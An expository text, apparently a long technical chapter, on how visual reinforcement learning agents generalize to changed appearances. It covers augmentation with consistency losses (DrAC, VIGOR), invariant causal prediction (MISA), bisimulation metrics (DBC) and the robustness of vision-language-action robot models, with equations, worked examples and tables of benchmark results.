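Augmentation causes a different problem in PPO, which divides an action's probability under the current policy by its probability when the agent took it. Before any update, this ratio should be 1. Suppose the agent chose an action with probability 0.8 on the original frame but would choose it with probability 0.2 on a recoloured one. If PPO computes the current probability from the recoloured frame, the ratio starts at 0.25, as though the policy had already changed greatly. *Neuro-algorithmic Policies enable Fast Combinatorial Generalization* (2021) attributes the faulty policy gradients produced by simple augmentation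 to this mismatch.

Data-regularized actor-critic (DrAC) applies PPO's own objective to the original images and uses the altered ones only to enforce consistency. In the form that *Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL* (2021) gives, it maximizes

$$J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_r\,(G_\pi + G_V),$$

with

$$G_\pi = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_w(\cdot \mid f(s, \nu))\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad G_V = \big(V_w(f(s, \nu)) - V(s)\big)^2.$$

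The first term penalizes changes in the policy's action probabilities, and the second penalizes changes in the value. The weight $\alpha_r$ sets how much consistency matters relative to reward.

*Adaptive Data Exploitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reverses the order of the divergence, putting the original image first. Both orders give zero when the two policies match, but this one gives a larger penalty when the policy nearly rules out an action on the altered image that it would often take on the original. For example, suppose the policy gives two actions equal probability on the original image and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 on the altered one. The penalty is about 1.61 with the original image first and 0.64 with the altered image first.

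*Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares training with and without the consistency terms on three Procgen games, using greyscale images and random convolution. Augmentation without the terms could make agents perform far worse than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, while agents trained with the terms did about as well as PPO and sometimes significantly better.

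A policy that presses the same button on every frame is perfectly consistent, so training also needs the reward objective to rule out such policies.

### Why errors can compound when an agent plans

The methods so far choose actions directly from the current image. An agent that learns a model of its environment can also plan, by predicting the results of several actions in a row. TD-MPC2, a widely used agent of this kind, first turns the image into a list of numbers called an encoding, $z_t$. A dynamics model $d$ then predicts the encoding that would follow an action:

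$$\hat z_{t+1} = d(z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+2} = d(\hat z_{t+1}, a_{t+1}), \quad \dots$$

In its usual setup, the agent compares hundreds of three-step action sequences using predicted rewards and values. It takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again when the next image arrives.

A new background can make the first encoding unlike any the dynamics model was trained on. Each later prediction then starts from the previous one, including its error. If every step multiplies the error by 1.5, it is 3.4 times as large after three steps and 58 times as large after ten. If every step multiplies it by less than 1, it shrinks. Planning again from a new image discards the accumulated error, but the new image has the same unfamiliar background, so its encoding can be off too.

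### VIGOR

Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, added three components to TD-MPC2 to deal with these errors:

1. **Mixed augmentation.** Every training image gets a random shift. A random half of each batch also gets an overlay, an equal blend of the image and a photograph of some unrelated place.
2. **Consistent predictions.** The dynamics model starts from the encoding of one of these images and predicts several steps ahead. Its target at each step is the encoding of the real later image with only a shift, $z^w$. The loss for one step is
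$$L_{\text{DC}} = \|\hat z_{t+1} - z^w_{t+1}\|^2.$$
The target counts as a constant, so training moves the prediction towards it and not the reverse.
3. **Consistent encodings.** For each frame, a further loss compares the encoding with an overlay, $z^{ws}$, to the encoding without one, after scaling both to length 1:
$$L_{\text{ES}} = \left\|\frac{z^{ws}_t}{\|z^{ws}_t\|} - \frac{z^w_t}{\|z^w_t\|}\right\|^2.$$

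An encoder that gave every image the same output would satisfy both losses, but the network also has to predict rewards and values from its encodings.

Park and colleagues trained agents in ordinary versions of six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and four simulated robot-arm tasks from Robosuite. They then tested the agents without further training under the RL-ViGen protocol. On the Control Suite, they varied seven things separately, each at two levels of difficulty: the colour of the agent's body, the background colour, a video in the background, the camera's position, and the position, colour and movement of the light. On Robosuite, they used prepared scenes that combined such changes at three levels of difficulty. The scores below are averages over all tasks, changes and levels, from ten training runs.

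| Method | Main idea | Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Planning with a learned model | 599 | 40 |
| Dr. G | Learned model trained to match different views | 624 | 54 |
| DrQ-v2 | Random shifts | 626 | 41 |
| DreamerV3 | Policy trained inside a learned model | 635 | 64 |
| HRSSM | DreamerV3 adapted to keep task-relevant information | 663 | 45 |
| SimGRL | Shifts and overlays on every image | 710 | 40 |
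| SVEA | Clean targets with strong augmentation | 726 | 83 |
| SRM | Removal of random image frequencies | 752 | 92 |
| VIGOR | Mixed augmentation with two consistency losses | 778 | 132 |

VIGOR's lead over SRM was small but clear on the Control Suite. On Robosuite, VIGOR's mean score was 44% higher, but its interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) was only 16% higher, at 58.7 against 50.5, with overlapping confidence intervals. Much of the advantage in the mean therefore came from the highest-scoring episodes. VIGOR averaged only 35 for lifting a cube and 16 for fitting a nut onto a peg.

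#### How much performance is still lost?

Park and colleagues plot the scores without distractions but do not give the numbers, so the remaining loss is hard to state exactly. On two Robosuite tasks, VIGOR's average fell from 332 at the easy level to 237 at the hard level and 146 at the extreme level. On two Control Suite tasks, it fell from 864 to 781.

In Kostrikov and colleagues' tests without distractions, DrQ averaged 866 on five of VIGOR's six Control Suite tasks. VIGOR averaged 745 on the same five with distractions, about 14% less. On the running task, DrQ scored 660 and VIGOR scored 462. The agents and training times also differed, so this rough comparison does not measure how much the distractions lowered VIGOR's scores.

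#### Which parts of VIGOR matter?

To test the mixed augmentation, Park and colleagues trained other versions of VIGOR on two tasks from each benchmark. The table gives these versions' test scores as a percentage of VIGOR's.

| Augmentation in training | Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts on every image | 83% | 47% |
| Overlays on every image | 48% | 62% |
| Shifts and overlays on every image | 62% | 79% |
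| Shifts on every image, overlays on half | 100% | 100% |

Uniform strong augmentation did worst on the Control Suite, where the agent often failed to learn the task even in training. Augmentation meant to help with the second hurdle had made the first one harder. On Robosuite, where the test scenes differed more from training, overlays on every image worked better than shifts alone. Park and colleagues also tried uneven splits, which all did worse than the even split on both benchmarks. Overlaying two-thirds of the images gave 88% of VIGOR's score on the Control Suite and 87% on Robosuite, while overlaying a fifth gave 96% and 75%.

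The claim that errors compound in planning has mixed support. TD-MPC2 had the lowest average on both benchmarks, but DrQ-v2, which has no learned model, did almost as badly. Removing VIGOR's losses gives better evidence. Its Robosuite score fell to 46% of the full version's without the loss on predictions, and to 88% without the loss on encodings. Making the encodings agree was therefore not enough to make the predictions reliable. Park and colleagues trained VIGOR with plans of five and ten steps and reached similar final returns, but those learning curves don't measure how well longer plans work under visual distractions.

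DreamerV3 does not plan when it acts, but a visual error can still persist because its memory carries information from earlier images into later decisions. Adding VIGOR's components raised DreamerV3's average from 635 to 768 on the Control Suite and from 64 to 98 on Robosuite, but also noticeably lowered its final training returns on the running task and on opening a door.

### Choosing harmless changes

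All these methods assume that the altered image has the same action values as the original. Kostrikov and colleagues state the condition as

$$Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, \nu), a)$$

for every state, action and random parameter. They warn that many transformations used in image classification would not preserve rewards in reinforcement learning. Mirroring a maze, for example, reverses the correct turns.

Colour can matter too. In Ms. Pac-Man, ghosts turn blue when the player can eat them, so an augmentation that randomly recolours ghosts would hide whether to chase them or run away. Suppose two equally common situations, one with edible ghosts and one with dangerous ghosts, have values of 10 and 2 and look identical after recolouring. The best single estimate for the altered image is then 6. If training also augments the next image, this 6 enters the targets for earlier states. SVEA's clean targets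 prevent that, but the second term of its loss still trains the network to predict values from an image that has lost the necessary information.

A change can also do no harm but fail to help. Scaling the brightness of a black background leaves it black, and so does random convolution unless the filter adds a constant. Neither change would expose the platform-game agents to anything like a purple background. Overlaying photographs would at least vary the background.

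The best augmentation differs even between similar games. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that random changes in colour worked best for Ninja and random convolution for Jumper, although both are platform games. One version of DrAC therefore selects augmentations during training, balancing those that have worked well so far against those it has rarely tried. If it selects them by training return, it may favour an augmentation that makes the familiar game easier to learn over one that helps the agent cope with a change in appearance.

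Rahman and Xue (2023), in *Adversarial Style Transfer for Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that random changes may alter something essential or produce images the agent will never encounter. Their alternative, ARPO, groups training images by visual similarity and trains a second network, the generator, to redraw an image in the style of another group. The generator is trained to change the policy's action probabilities, while the policy is trained to keep them the same. Another loss trains the generator to turn the new image back into the original, which makes it less likely to remove important objects.

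ARPO outperformed PPO and a simpler augmentation method on many Procgen games. But it groups images by the visual features of the whole image, so the groups may reflect what is happening in the game as well as the visual style. The styles also come from the training images, so if those had only black backgrounds, ARPO would have no purple style to apply.

### Changes that training left out

Varying one nuisance feature can make an agent rely more on another. If we extend the single-number example to three inputs, $(s, c_1 s, c_2 s)$, with both $c_1$ and $c_2$ equal to 1 in ordinary training, gradient descent from zero gives each input a weight of $-\tfrac13$. If training randomizes only $c_1$, the weight on $c_1 s$ goes to zero and the other two weights each become $-\tfrac12$.

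| Training | Final weights | Cost when only $c_2$ becomes $-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| No variation | $(-\tfrac13, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13)$ | $0.44s^2$ |
| Random $c_1$ | $(-\tfrac12, 0, -\tfrac12)$ | $s^2$ |
| Random $c_1$ and $c_2$ | $(-1, 0, 0)$ | 0 |

The partly randomized policy is fully robust to changes in $c_1$ but more than twice as costly as the original when $c_2$ changes.

Experiments with real images also show that the kind of variation matters. Hansen and colleagues tested SVEA on five control tasks with random colours and with natural videos in the background. These are the average scores:

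| Method | Random colours | Video backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ with shifts | 603 | 578 |
| SVEA with random convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA with random overlay | 889 | 848 |

Random convolution and photo overlays worked equally well for new colours, but overlays helped much more with videos. Random convolution changes the colours of a plain background without adding new shapes, whereas overlaying a photograph changes the colours and adds shapes.

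Park and colleagues argue that VIGOR's robustness comes from its consistency losses, not its choice of augmentation. On three tasks, versions trained with overlays, random convolution or the removal of image frequencies all kept high average scores. But the score of the random convolution version dropped sharply on background videos, so the choice of augmentation still mattered for that test. SimGRL, which overlays every training image, had the highest score on the harder videos, above VIGOR with overlays.

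None of the methods stayed reliable when Park and colleagues rotated the camera, which they had not done in training. VIGOR had handled small changes in the camera's position, but rotation changes the apparent shapes of objects and how they overlap. In the cart-and-pole task, rotation sometimes moved the agent out of the picture, so missing information explains part of the failure.

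## Can the policy learn to ignore what is irrelevant?

Augmentation works only if someone already knows which changes are harmless. Another approach is to use rewards and transitions to learn which features matter. A feature matters if it affects the reward, either directly or through its effect on other features. An encoder that kept only these features would give the policy the same input on any background, so a policy that was optimal in training would remain optimal when the background changed.

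### One latent state for each observation

This plan can work only if the image contains enough information to recover the latent state. The block MDP formalizes this assumption. An emission function $q(x \mid s)$, like the renderer in the earlier formulas, turns latent states into observations. Each observation $x$ can come from only one latent state, so the observations fall into separate blocks, one per latent state. A perfect encoder maps every observation to its block.

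*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle et al., 2020) extends the idea to a family of environments that share latent states, transitions and rewards but have different emission functions $q_e$. The extension requires that no two latent states produce the same observation, even in different environments. The mirror-image mazes described earlier violate this condition, but black and purple versions of the platform game satisfy it as long as the character and the obstacles stay visible.

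A perfect encoder then exists, but the agent may have no way to find it. If the purple frames share nothing with the black ones, the agent cannot learn from black frames which block a purple frame belongs to. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the problem can be arbitrarily hard in this case, so they focus on emission functions that overlap in a structured way. In the simplest version, the observation is a list of variables, some of which make up the latent state while the rest are nuisances.

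They also allow the nuisance variables to change over time and depend on the latent state, as long as these variables never affect the latent state or the reward. An example is the clouds in *Sonic*, which move backwards as the character moves forwards.

### Features that predict equally well everywhere

To find the relevant variables, the researchers borrowed invariant causal prediction (ICP), a method that Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen developed for supervised learning in 2016. ICP compares data from several environments to find variables whose relationship to a target is the same in all of them. It treats relationships that change between environments as unreliable.

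In an invented example, the reward is a number $s$ with variance 1. The agent observes $s$ with added noise of variance 1, and a noise-free nuisance variable $cs$, where $c = 1$ in one training environment and $c = 2$ in the other. Ordinary regression on the combined data gives the noisy signal a weight of $\tfrac{1}{11}$ and the nuisance a weight of $\tfrac{6}{11}$. The best weight on the noisy signal alone is $\tfrac12$ in both environments, so its relationship to the reward is invariant. The best weight on the nuisance alone is 1 in the first environment and $\tfrac12$ in the second, so ICP would reject it.

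| Predictor | Squared error at $c=1$ (training) | $c=2$ (training) | $c=3$ | $c=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on combined data | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 2.12 |
| Noisy signal only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The combined regression has much lower error in both training environments, so minimizing training error would select it. The invariant predictor is less accurate there, but its error is the same for every value of $c$. This stability has little benefit at $c = 3$ but a large one at $c = -1$.

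An agent has to predict future rewards as well as the present one, so a single application of ICP is not enough. The linear version of the researchers' algorithm, MISA (model-irrelevance state abstraction), works backwards from the reward:

1. It uses ICP to find the variables that predict the reward.
2. For each variable it finds, it uses ICP again to find what predicts that variable's next value.
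3. It repeats this until no new variables appear.

In CartPole, for example, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the reward. The second step adds their velocities, because these determine the next position and angle. The final set contains all the reward's causal ancestors, meaning every variable that affects it directly or through other variables.

Zhang and colleagues tested linear MISA on a system with three variables. The first two followed random walks, and the third was a noisy copy of the second variable's previous value. The algorithm kept only the first two variables after training on data from three environments with different noise. A linear predictor trained on those two had no generalization error when the researchers set the third variable to new values. A predictor trained on all three put some weight on the copy, and its error grew as the new values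 became more extreme.

ICP's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty variables have about a million possible subsets, and even a small 84 by 84 greyscale image has 7,056 pixels. Pixels are also poor candidates for causal variables, since an object occupies different pixels as it moves.

### What the training environments must contain

For linear systems, MISA can identify the right variables with high probability, but only under strong conditions. Given the present observation, the next values of different variables must be independent. Lyle gives the example of two variables set by the same hidden coin flip at every step. This system is Markov but violates the condition.

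Differences between environments must also come from interventions, which are changes that set or disturb particular variables while the rest of the system works as before. At test time, interventions may affect only nuisance variables. The training environments must include either an intervention on each variable or a suitable kind of intervention on all of them at once. The second option is why Lyle can say that two or three training environments may be enough in this restricted setting, whereas Procgen agents needed thousands of levels.

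The converse result in the thesis applies to the platform game. If a nuisance variable has the same value in every training environment, as when the background is always black, an encoder can keep it without doing worse in training and still fail when it changes. Like augmentation, MISA needs some variation in the background to discard it. Its advantage over augmentation is that nobody has to specify in advance which varying features are nuisances.

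### MISA with images

For images, Zhang and colleagues replaced the search over variables with neural networks. All environments share one encoder, $\phi$, which is meant to keep the latent state. Each environment also has its own encoder, $\psi_e$, for everything else. Separate dynamics models predict how the two encodings will change after an action, and a decoder combines the predictions into the next image. The shared encoding must also predict the reward.

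Nothing so far stops $\phi$ from encoding the background. A classifier therefore tries to tell from $\phi$'s output which environment an image came from, and $\phi$ learns to make it as uncertain as possible. The full loss is

$$J_D + \alpha_R J_R - \alpha_C H(C(\phi)),$$

where $J_D$ is the error in the predicted images, $J_R$ the error in the predicted rewards, and $H(C(\phi))$ the entropy of the classifier's output. With two environments, the entropy is highest when the classifier gives each a probability of one half. IDAAC's discriminator works in much the same way, but it guesses the order of frames instead of their environment.

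The penalty can remove useful information if the agent visits different situations in different environments. Suppose an agent gets further on black backgrounds than on blue ones. The character's position then helps the classifier identify the environment, so the penalty pushes $\phi$ to remove the position as well as the colour. Lyle describes these differences in visited states as a difficulty for full reinforcement learning, especially early in training.

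The researchers ran three experiments with this version, each with two training environments and ten training runs.

| Task | What changed | How the network learned | Result in new environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict what a simulated running robot will do | Background colour | Prediction from images | Lower error than the alternatives |
| Copy an expert on the same robot | Camera angle | Imitation from images | Error rose, but more slowly than the alternatives |
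| Swing up and balance a pole | Scale of a nuisance variable | Reinforcement learning from a list of variables | Much smaller generalization gap |

In the background test, when MISA was trained on only one colour, its encoding still contained information about the background. Combining data from two colours without the invariance penalty helped, but not as much as MISA did. Invariant risk minimization, a related method for learning features on which the same linear predictor is best in every environment, improved very slowly and was hard to tune.

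The camera result is limited because, even with MISA, the error in the predicted actions on the unfamiliar angle increased as training went on. A new angle changes the position and shape of everything in the picture, so the encoder has to learn more than which parts to discard. The researchers also measured only errors in single actions, not how well the robot ran.

Only the pole task involved training a policy by reinforcement learning. Its observations included a label for the environment and an extra copy of one state variable, multiplied by 1 or 2 in training and by 3 in testing. The researchers added noise to the real variable so that the policy would be more likely to rely on the clean copy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trained on the combined data had a far larger gap than MISA, and it failed even without the noise. This is direct evidence about the second hurdle, but the agent received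 no images.

For learned encoders, Zhang and colleagues prove only a conditional bound. Let $\delta$ be the largest prediction error in training and $L$ a limit on how sharply the dynamics vary with the encoding. The average prediction error in a new environment is then at most

$$\delta + 2L\,W_1,$$

where $W_1$ is the distance between the distributions of encodings in the two environments. If the encoder removes the background completely and the agent visits the same situations, $W_1$ is zero and the training error carries over. Nobody can calculate $W_1$ without data from the new environment, however, so the bound can't certify an encoder in advance.

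### Bisimulation

MISA finds out what to discard by comparing environments, whereas bisimulation compares individual states by what happens next. Two states are bisimilar if, for each action, both have the same expected reward and the same probability of reaching each group of bisimilar states. For a robot that washes dishes, two views of a kitchen with the same dirty plates in the same places are bisimilar even if the wallpaper differs.

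This definition is all or nothing, so a tiny difference in reward makes two states distinct. A bisimulation metric measures how different they are:

$$d(s_i, s_j) = \max_a \big[(1-c)\,|R(s_i,a) - R(s_j,a)| + c\,W_1(P(\cdot \mid s_i,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s_j,a);\, d)\big].$$

The first part compares immediate rewards. The second uses the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the smallest average distance, measured by $d$ itself, that probability must move to turn one next-state distribution into the other. If each action has only one possible outcome, $W_1$ is just the distance between the two next states. The number $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts.

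A corridor has two positions, one near the goal and one far from it. Moving right from the far position leads to the near one and earns no reward. Moving right from the near position earns 1 and ends the episode. Staying put earns nothing. The corridor is either black or purple, and its colour never changes during an episode. Here $c = 0.9$.

The near position gives two states, one in each colour. Going right earns 1 and ends the episode in both, so it contributes nothing to the distance between them. Staying put leads back to the same two states, so it contributes 0.9 times that distance. An initial guess of 1 for the distance falls to 0.9, then 0.81, and to about 0.005 after 50 rounds of calculation, approaching the true distance of 0.

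Going right earns 1 from the near position and 0 from the far one, which contributes 0.1 to the distance between them. Going right also ends the episode from the near position, but from the far position it leads to the near one. The end of the episode and the near position are 0.1 apart, because the near position still offers a reward of 1. The distance between near and far is therefore $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$.

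| Pair of observations | Pixels that differ | Bisimulation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Near on black, near on purple | Most | 0 |
| Far on black, far on purple | Most | 0 |
| Near on black, far on black | Few | 0.19 |
| Near on black, far on purple | Most | 0.19 |

An encoder that matched these distances would do the opposite of image networks, which usually place frames close together when their pixels are similar. But the calculation used the rewards and transitions on purple. An agent that has only played on black has no such data, so the metric gives its encoder no target for purple frames.

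Bisimulation can also preserve information the policy doesn't need. The two opening screens in the Ninja example share a best action but have different values, so their bisimulation distance cannot be zero. An encoder that matches the metric on the training levels has to represent the screens differently, perhaps by using their backgrounds.

### Deep Bisimulation for Control

The maximum over actions makes the metric impractical for images and continuous controls. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, used a version that follows the agent's current policy instead. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), takes pairs of stored observations, encodes them as $z_i$ and $z_j$, and minimizes

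$$\big(\|z_i - z_j\|_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\,W_2(\hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_i, a_i),\, \hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_j, a_j))\big)^2.$$

Here $\hat P$ is a learned model that predicts the next encoding as a Gaussian distribution, and the bars mark encodings that the update treats as constants. $W_2$ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance with a simple formula for Gaussians. If the two predictions are equally spread out, $W_2$ is the distance between their centres. SAC trains the policy on these encodings, so DBC is a reinforcement learning method and has to clear both hurdles.

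Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated control tasks with plain backgrounds, moving coloured circles and natural videos. On plain backgrounds, a method that learns by reconstructing whole images generally did best. DBC's results stayed steady when the circles were added, and with videos it did substantially better than the reconstruction and contrastive methods. Reconstruction methods are trained to encode every visible detail, including irrelevant ones, whereas DBC's loss does not encourage encoding a background that affects neither rewards nor transitions.

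The researchers trained and tested most of these agents with the same kind of background. In a zero-shot test, they trained an agent with the circles moving behind the robot, then replaced the circles with natural videos. They report that the agent had learned to ignore the background whatever it contained. The moving circles provided variation during training that a fixed background lacks.

In a simulated highway drive, DBC covered an average of 179 metres per episode, compared with 123 for SAC and 107 for DeepMDP, which learns its encoder by predicting rewards and next encodings. However, DeepMDP's collisions were milder than DBC's. The scenery included clouds, shadows and changing light, but the experiment did not withhold any of these conditions from training, so part of DBC's advantage may come from learning the task faster.

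### When the encodings collapse or explode

DBC depends on rewards to tell states apart, and Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) show in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* that it can fail when rewards are rare. Until the agent finds a reward, every pair of states has a reward difference of 0, so an encoder that maps all images to a single point has zero loss. The original metric avoids this because it considers every action, including those the agent never chooses. In the corridor, a policy that always stays put earns nothing anywhere, so the metric computed for that policy puts near and far at distance 0 and the policy receives no information about where it is.

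They prove that, with deterministic transitions and DBC's weights, the average distance between two randomly chosen states is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times their average reward difference. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, and one state in a thousand gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. Two random states then differ in reward by about 0.002 on average, so their average distance is about 0.2, although the metric allows distances up to 100. Most states are therefore very close together, even with a perfect encoder.

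Encodings can also explode. DBC's target contains distances between the network's own encodings, so it bootstraps like TD learning and can diverge for the same reason. DBC is meant to help with the second hurdle, but this divergence is another form of the first. If the learned model predicts that the next encodings will be 1.2 times as far apart as the present ones, and $\gamma = 0.9$, then a pair with equal rewards has a target distance of $1.2 \times 0.9 = 1.08$ times its current distance, so each round of fitting increases the distance by 8%.

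Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prevent the explosion by limiting the length of every encoding to half the largest distance that the true metric allows. To prevent collapse, they add a reward for reaching states that the model predicts badly, and they train another network to infer the agent's action from two consecutive encodings. Training this network preserves information about what the agent controls, even before the agent finds a reward.

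The researchers tested these changes on a pole-balancing task in which the pole had to stay within 1% of the usual range to earn a reward. DBC's encodings exploded and it struggled. SAC, which uses no metric, solved the task but failed when the observations included many added noise variables. The repaired method solved both versions. On a pole-swinging task with rare rewards and natural videos, DBC made no progress, while the repaired method learned the task. The strengths of the extra rewards and losses still need tuning by trial and error.

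*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) still describes bisimulation metrics as hard to scale when rewards are sparse, and proposes one that does not collapse. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) applies a bisimulation loss to a learned model used for planning. The loss trains a compact encoding to keep the predicted consequences and drop irrelevant visual features.

### Is the metric responsible for the improvement?

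A metric that follows the current policy also has a circular weakness, since it can preserve the information that the policy should stop using. In the corridor, suppose the policy goes right on a black background and stays put on a purple one. The near position then earns a reward of 1 on black and 0 on purple, so the two observations are no longer equivalent under this policy and the encoder has to separate them. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) points out that even an optimal policy does not guarantee that the metric ignores noise, because such a policy could, for example, use the background to choose between two equally good actions.

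Their study compared five metric-learning methods with SAC and DeepMDP under many kinds of noise, on 20 control tasks where the agent observes a list of variables and 14 where it observes images. DBC consistently did worst of the seven. SAC and DeepMDP did well, and no method was best in every setting. Greyscale video backgrounds, the usual test in earlier work, were barely harder for SAC and DeepMDP than plain ones, so good scores on them are weak evidence that an encoder filters out distractions.

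Adding layer normalization to the encoder often mattered more than the choice of metric. These are average scores out of 1,000 on three noisy tasks without images, before and after adding layer normalization. SimSR was the best metric-learning method on such tasks.

| Task | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC | SimSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged running | 635 → 535 | 348 → 776 | 24 → 343 | 761 → 762 |
| Four-legged running | 234 → 484 | 381 → 891 | 220 → 291 | 847 → 833 |
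| Turning an object with a finger | 178 → 496 | 168 → 926 | 98 → 96 | 885 → 917 |

SimSR already normalized its encodings, which explains why it gained so little. With normalization, DeepMDP matched SimSR without using a metric. Normalization also stabilizes TD learning, so some of the improvements that earlier papers credited to better representations may have come from clearing the first hurdle.

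Luo and colleagues also measured directly how well an encoder filters noise. Let $D_+$ be the average distance between encodings of the same situation with different noise, and $D_-$ the average distance between encodings of randomly chosen observations. Their denoising factor is

$$\frac{D_- - D_+}{D_- + D_+}.$$

It equals 1 for a perfect encoder and 0 for one that separates different noise as much as different situations. To isolate the effect of the metric, they trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone, using data collected by a SAC agent. This encoder filtered out some noise, but less than one trained just to predict its own next output.

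That comparison used noise drawn afresh at every step. Because such noise is unpredictable, an encoder that learns by prediction benefits from dropping it. But a purple background that stays the same throughout an episode is perfectly predictable, so prediction alone gives the encoder no reason to discard it. The study's main comparisons also used the same kind of noise in training and testing. They therefore show how well agents learn despite distractions, not how well they cope with unfamiliar ones.

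### Does pretraining supply the invariance?

Pretraining an encoder on millions of varied images exposes it to purple backgrounds, dim rooms and odd camera angles before the agent starts training. The encoder may then recognize a cup in any light, which would help with failures caused by misidentifying objects. But it cannot determine which objects matter for a task it was not trained on.

Even with a perfect pretrained encoder, the policy would still have to learn what to ignore. If the encoder represented the background's brightness correctly but training used only black backgrounds, the policy's weight on brightness would keep its random starting value, as in the earlier example, and the policy could fail on purple backgrounds. An encoder that discarded colour would avoid this, but it would also remove the information about which ghosts are edible in Ms. Pac-Man.

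Robotics offers the largest tests of pretraining. A vision-language-action model maps camera images and a written instruction to a robot's movements. Developers usually start with a network pretrained on images and text, then train it to imitate human demonstrations. The demonstrations are fixed targets, so these models avoid the bootstrapping problems of the first hurdle, and their failures are evidence only about the second.

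Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before Acting*, examined how three such models use what the camera shows. They located the robot arm and the object it was handling in scenes from 1,500 recorded trajectories, then erased the corresponding parts of the network's internal representation in one layer at a time. Erasing them in early layers made the predicted movements much worse, while erasing them in the deepest layers made little difference. They conclude that visual information fades as it passes through the network. The result could instead mean that earlier layers had already passed the necessary information to the parts of the network that produce the movements.

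Their own model, DeepVision-VLA, feeds features from a second pretrained image network into the deeper layers. It uses the early layers' attention to keep only the second network's features from relevant regions. The original image features still pass through the model, so the background can still influence its movements. DeepVision-VLA outperformed earlier models by 9.0% on ten simulated tasks and by 7.5% on four tasks with real two-armed robots. It learned by imitation, and these averages don't measure how much of its skill it keeps when the scene's appearance changes.

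*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests robustness more directly by altering LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The changes cover seven factors, including lighting, background, camera position and the robot's starting pose. Models trained mainly by imitation that succeeded about 95% of the time on the original tasks fell below 30% under modest changes. New camera positions and new starting poses were especially damaging. Of these two, only the camera change is superficial, because a new starting pose alters the latent state.

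In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues report that success rates above 90% fell to zero when they changed the objects, their positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Some models still made the same grasping movement after an unrelated item had replaced the target. Most of those changes alter the task itself, so the drop suggests that the models had memorized movements, but it is weaker evidence of how they respond to changes in appearance.

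*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares a vision-language-action model trained further with reinforcement learning (PPO) to one trained on more demonstrations. The PPO-trained model handled new instructions and disturbances during movement clearly better, but the two were about equally robust to visual changes. Through trial and error, a robot can learn to recover from its own mistakes, but it sees new backgrounds only if the training environment contains them.
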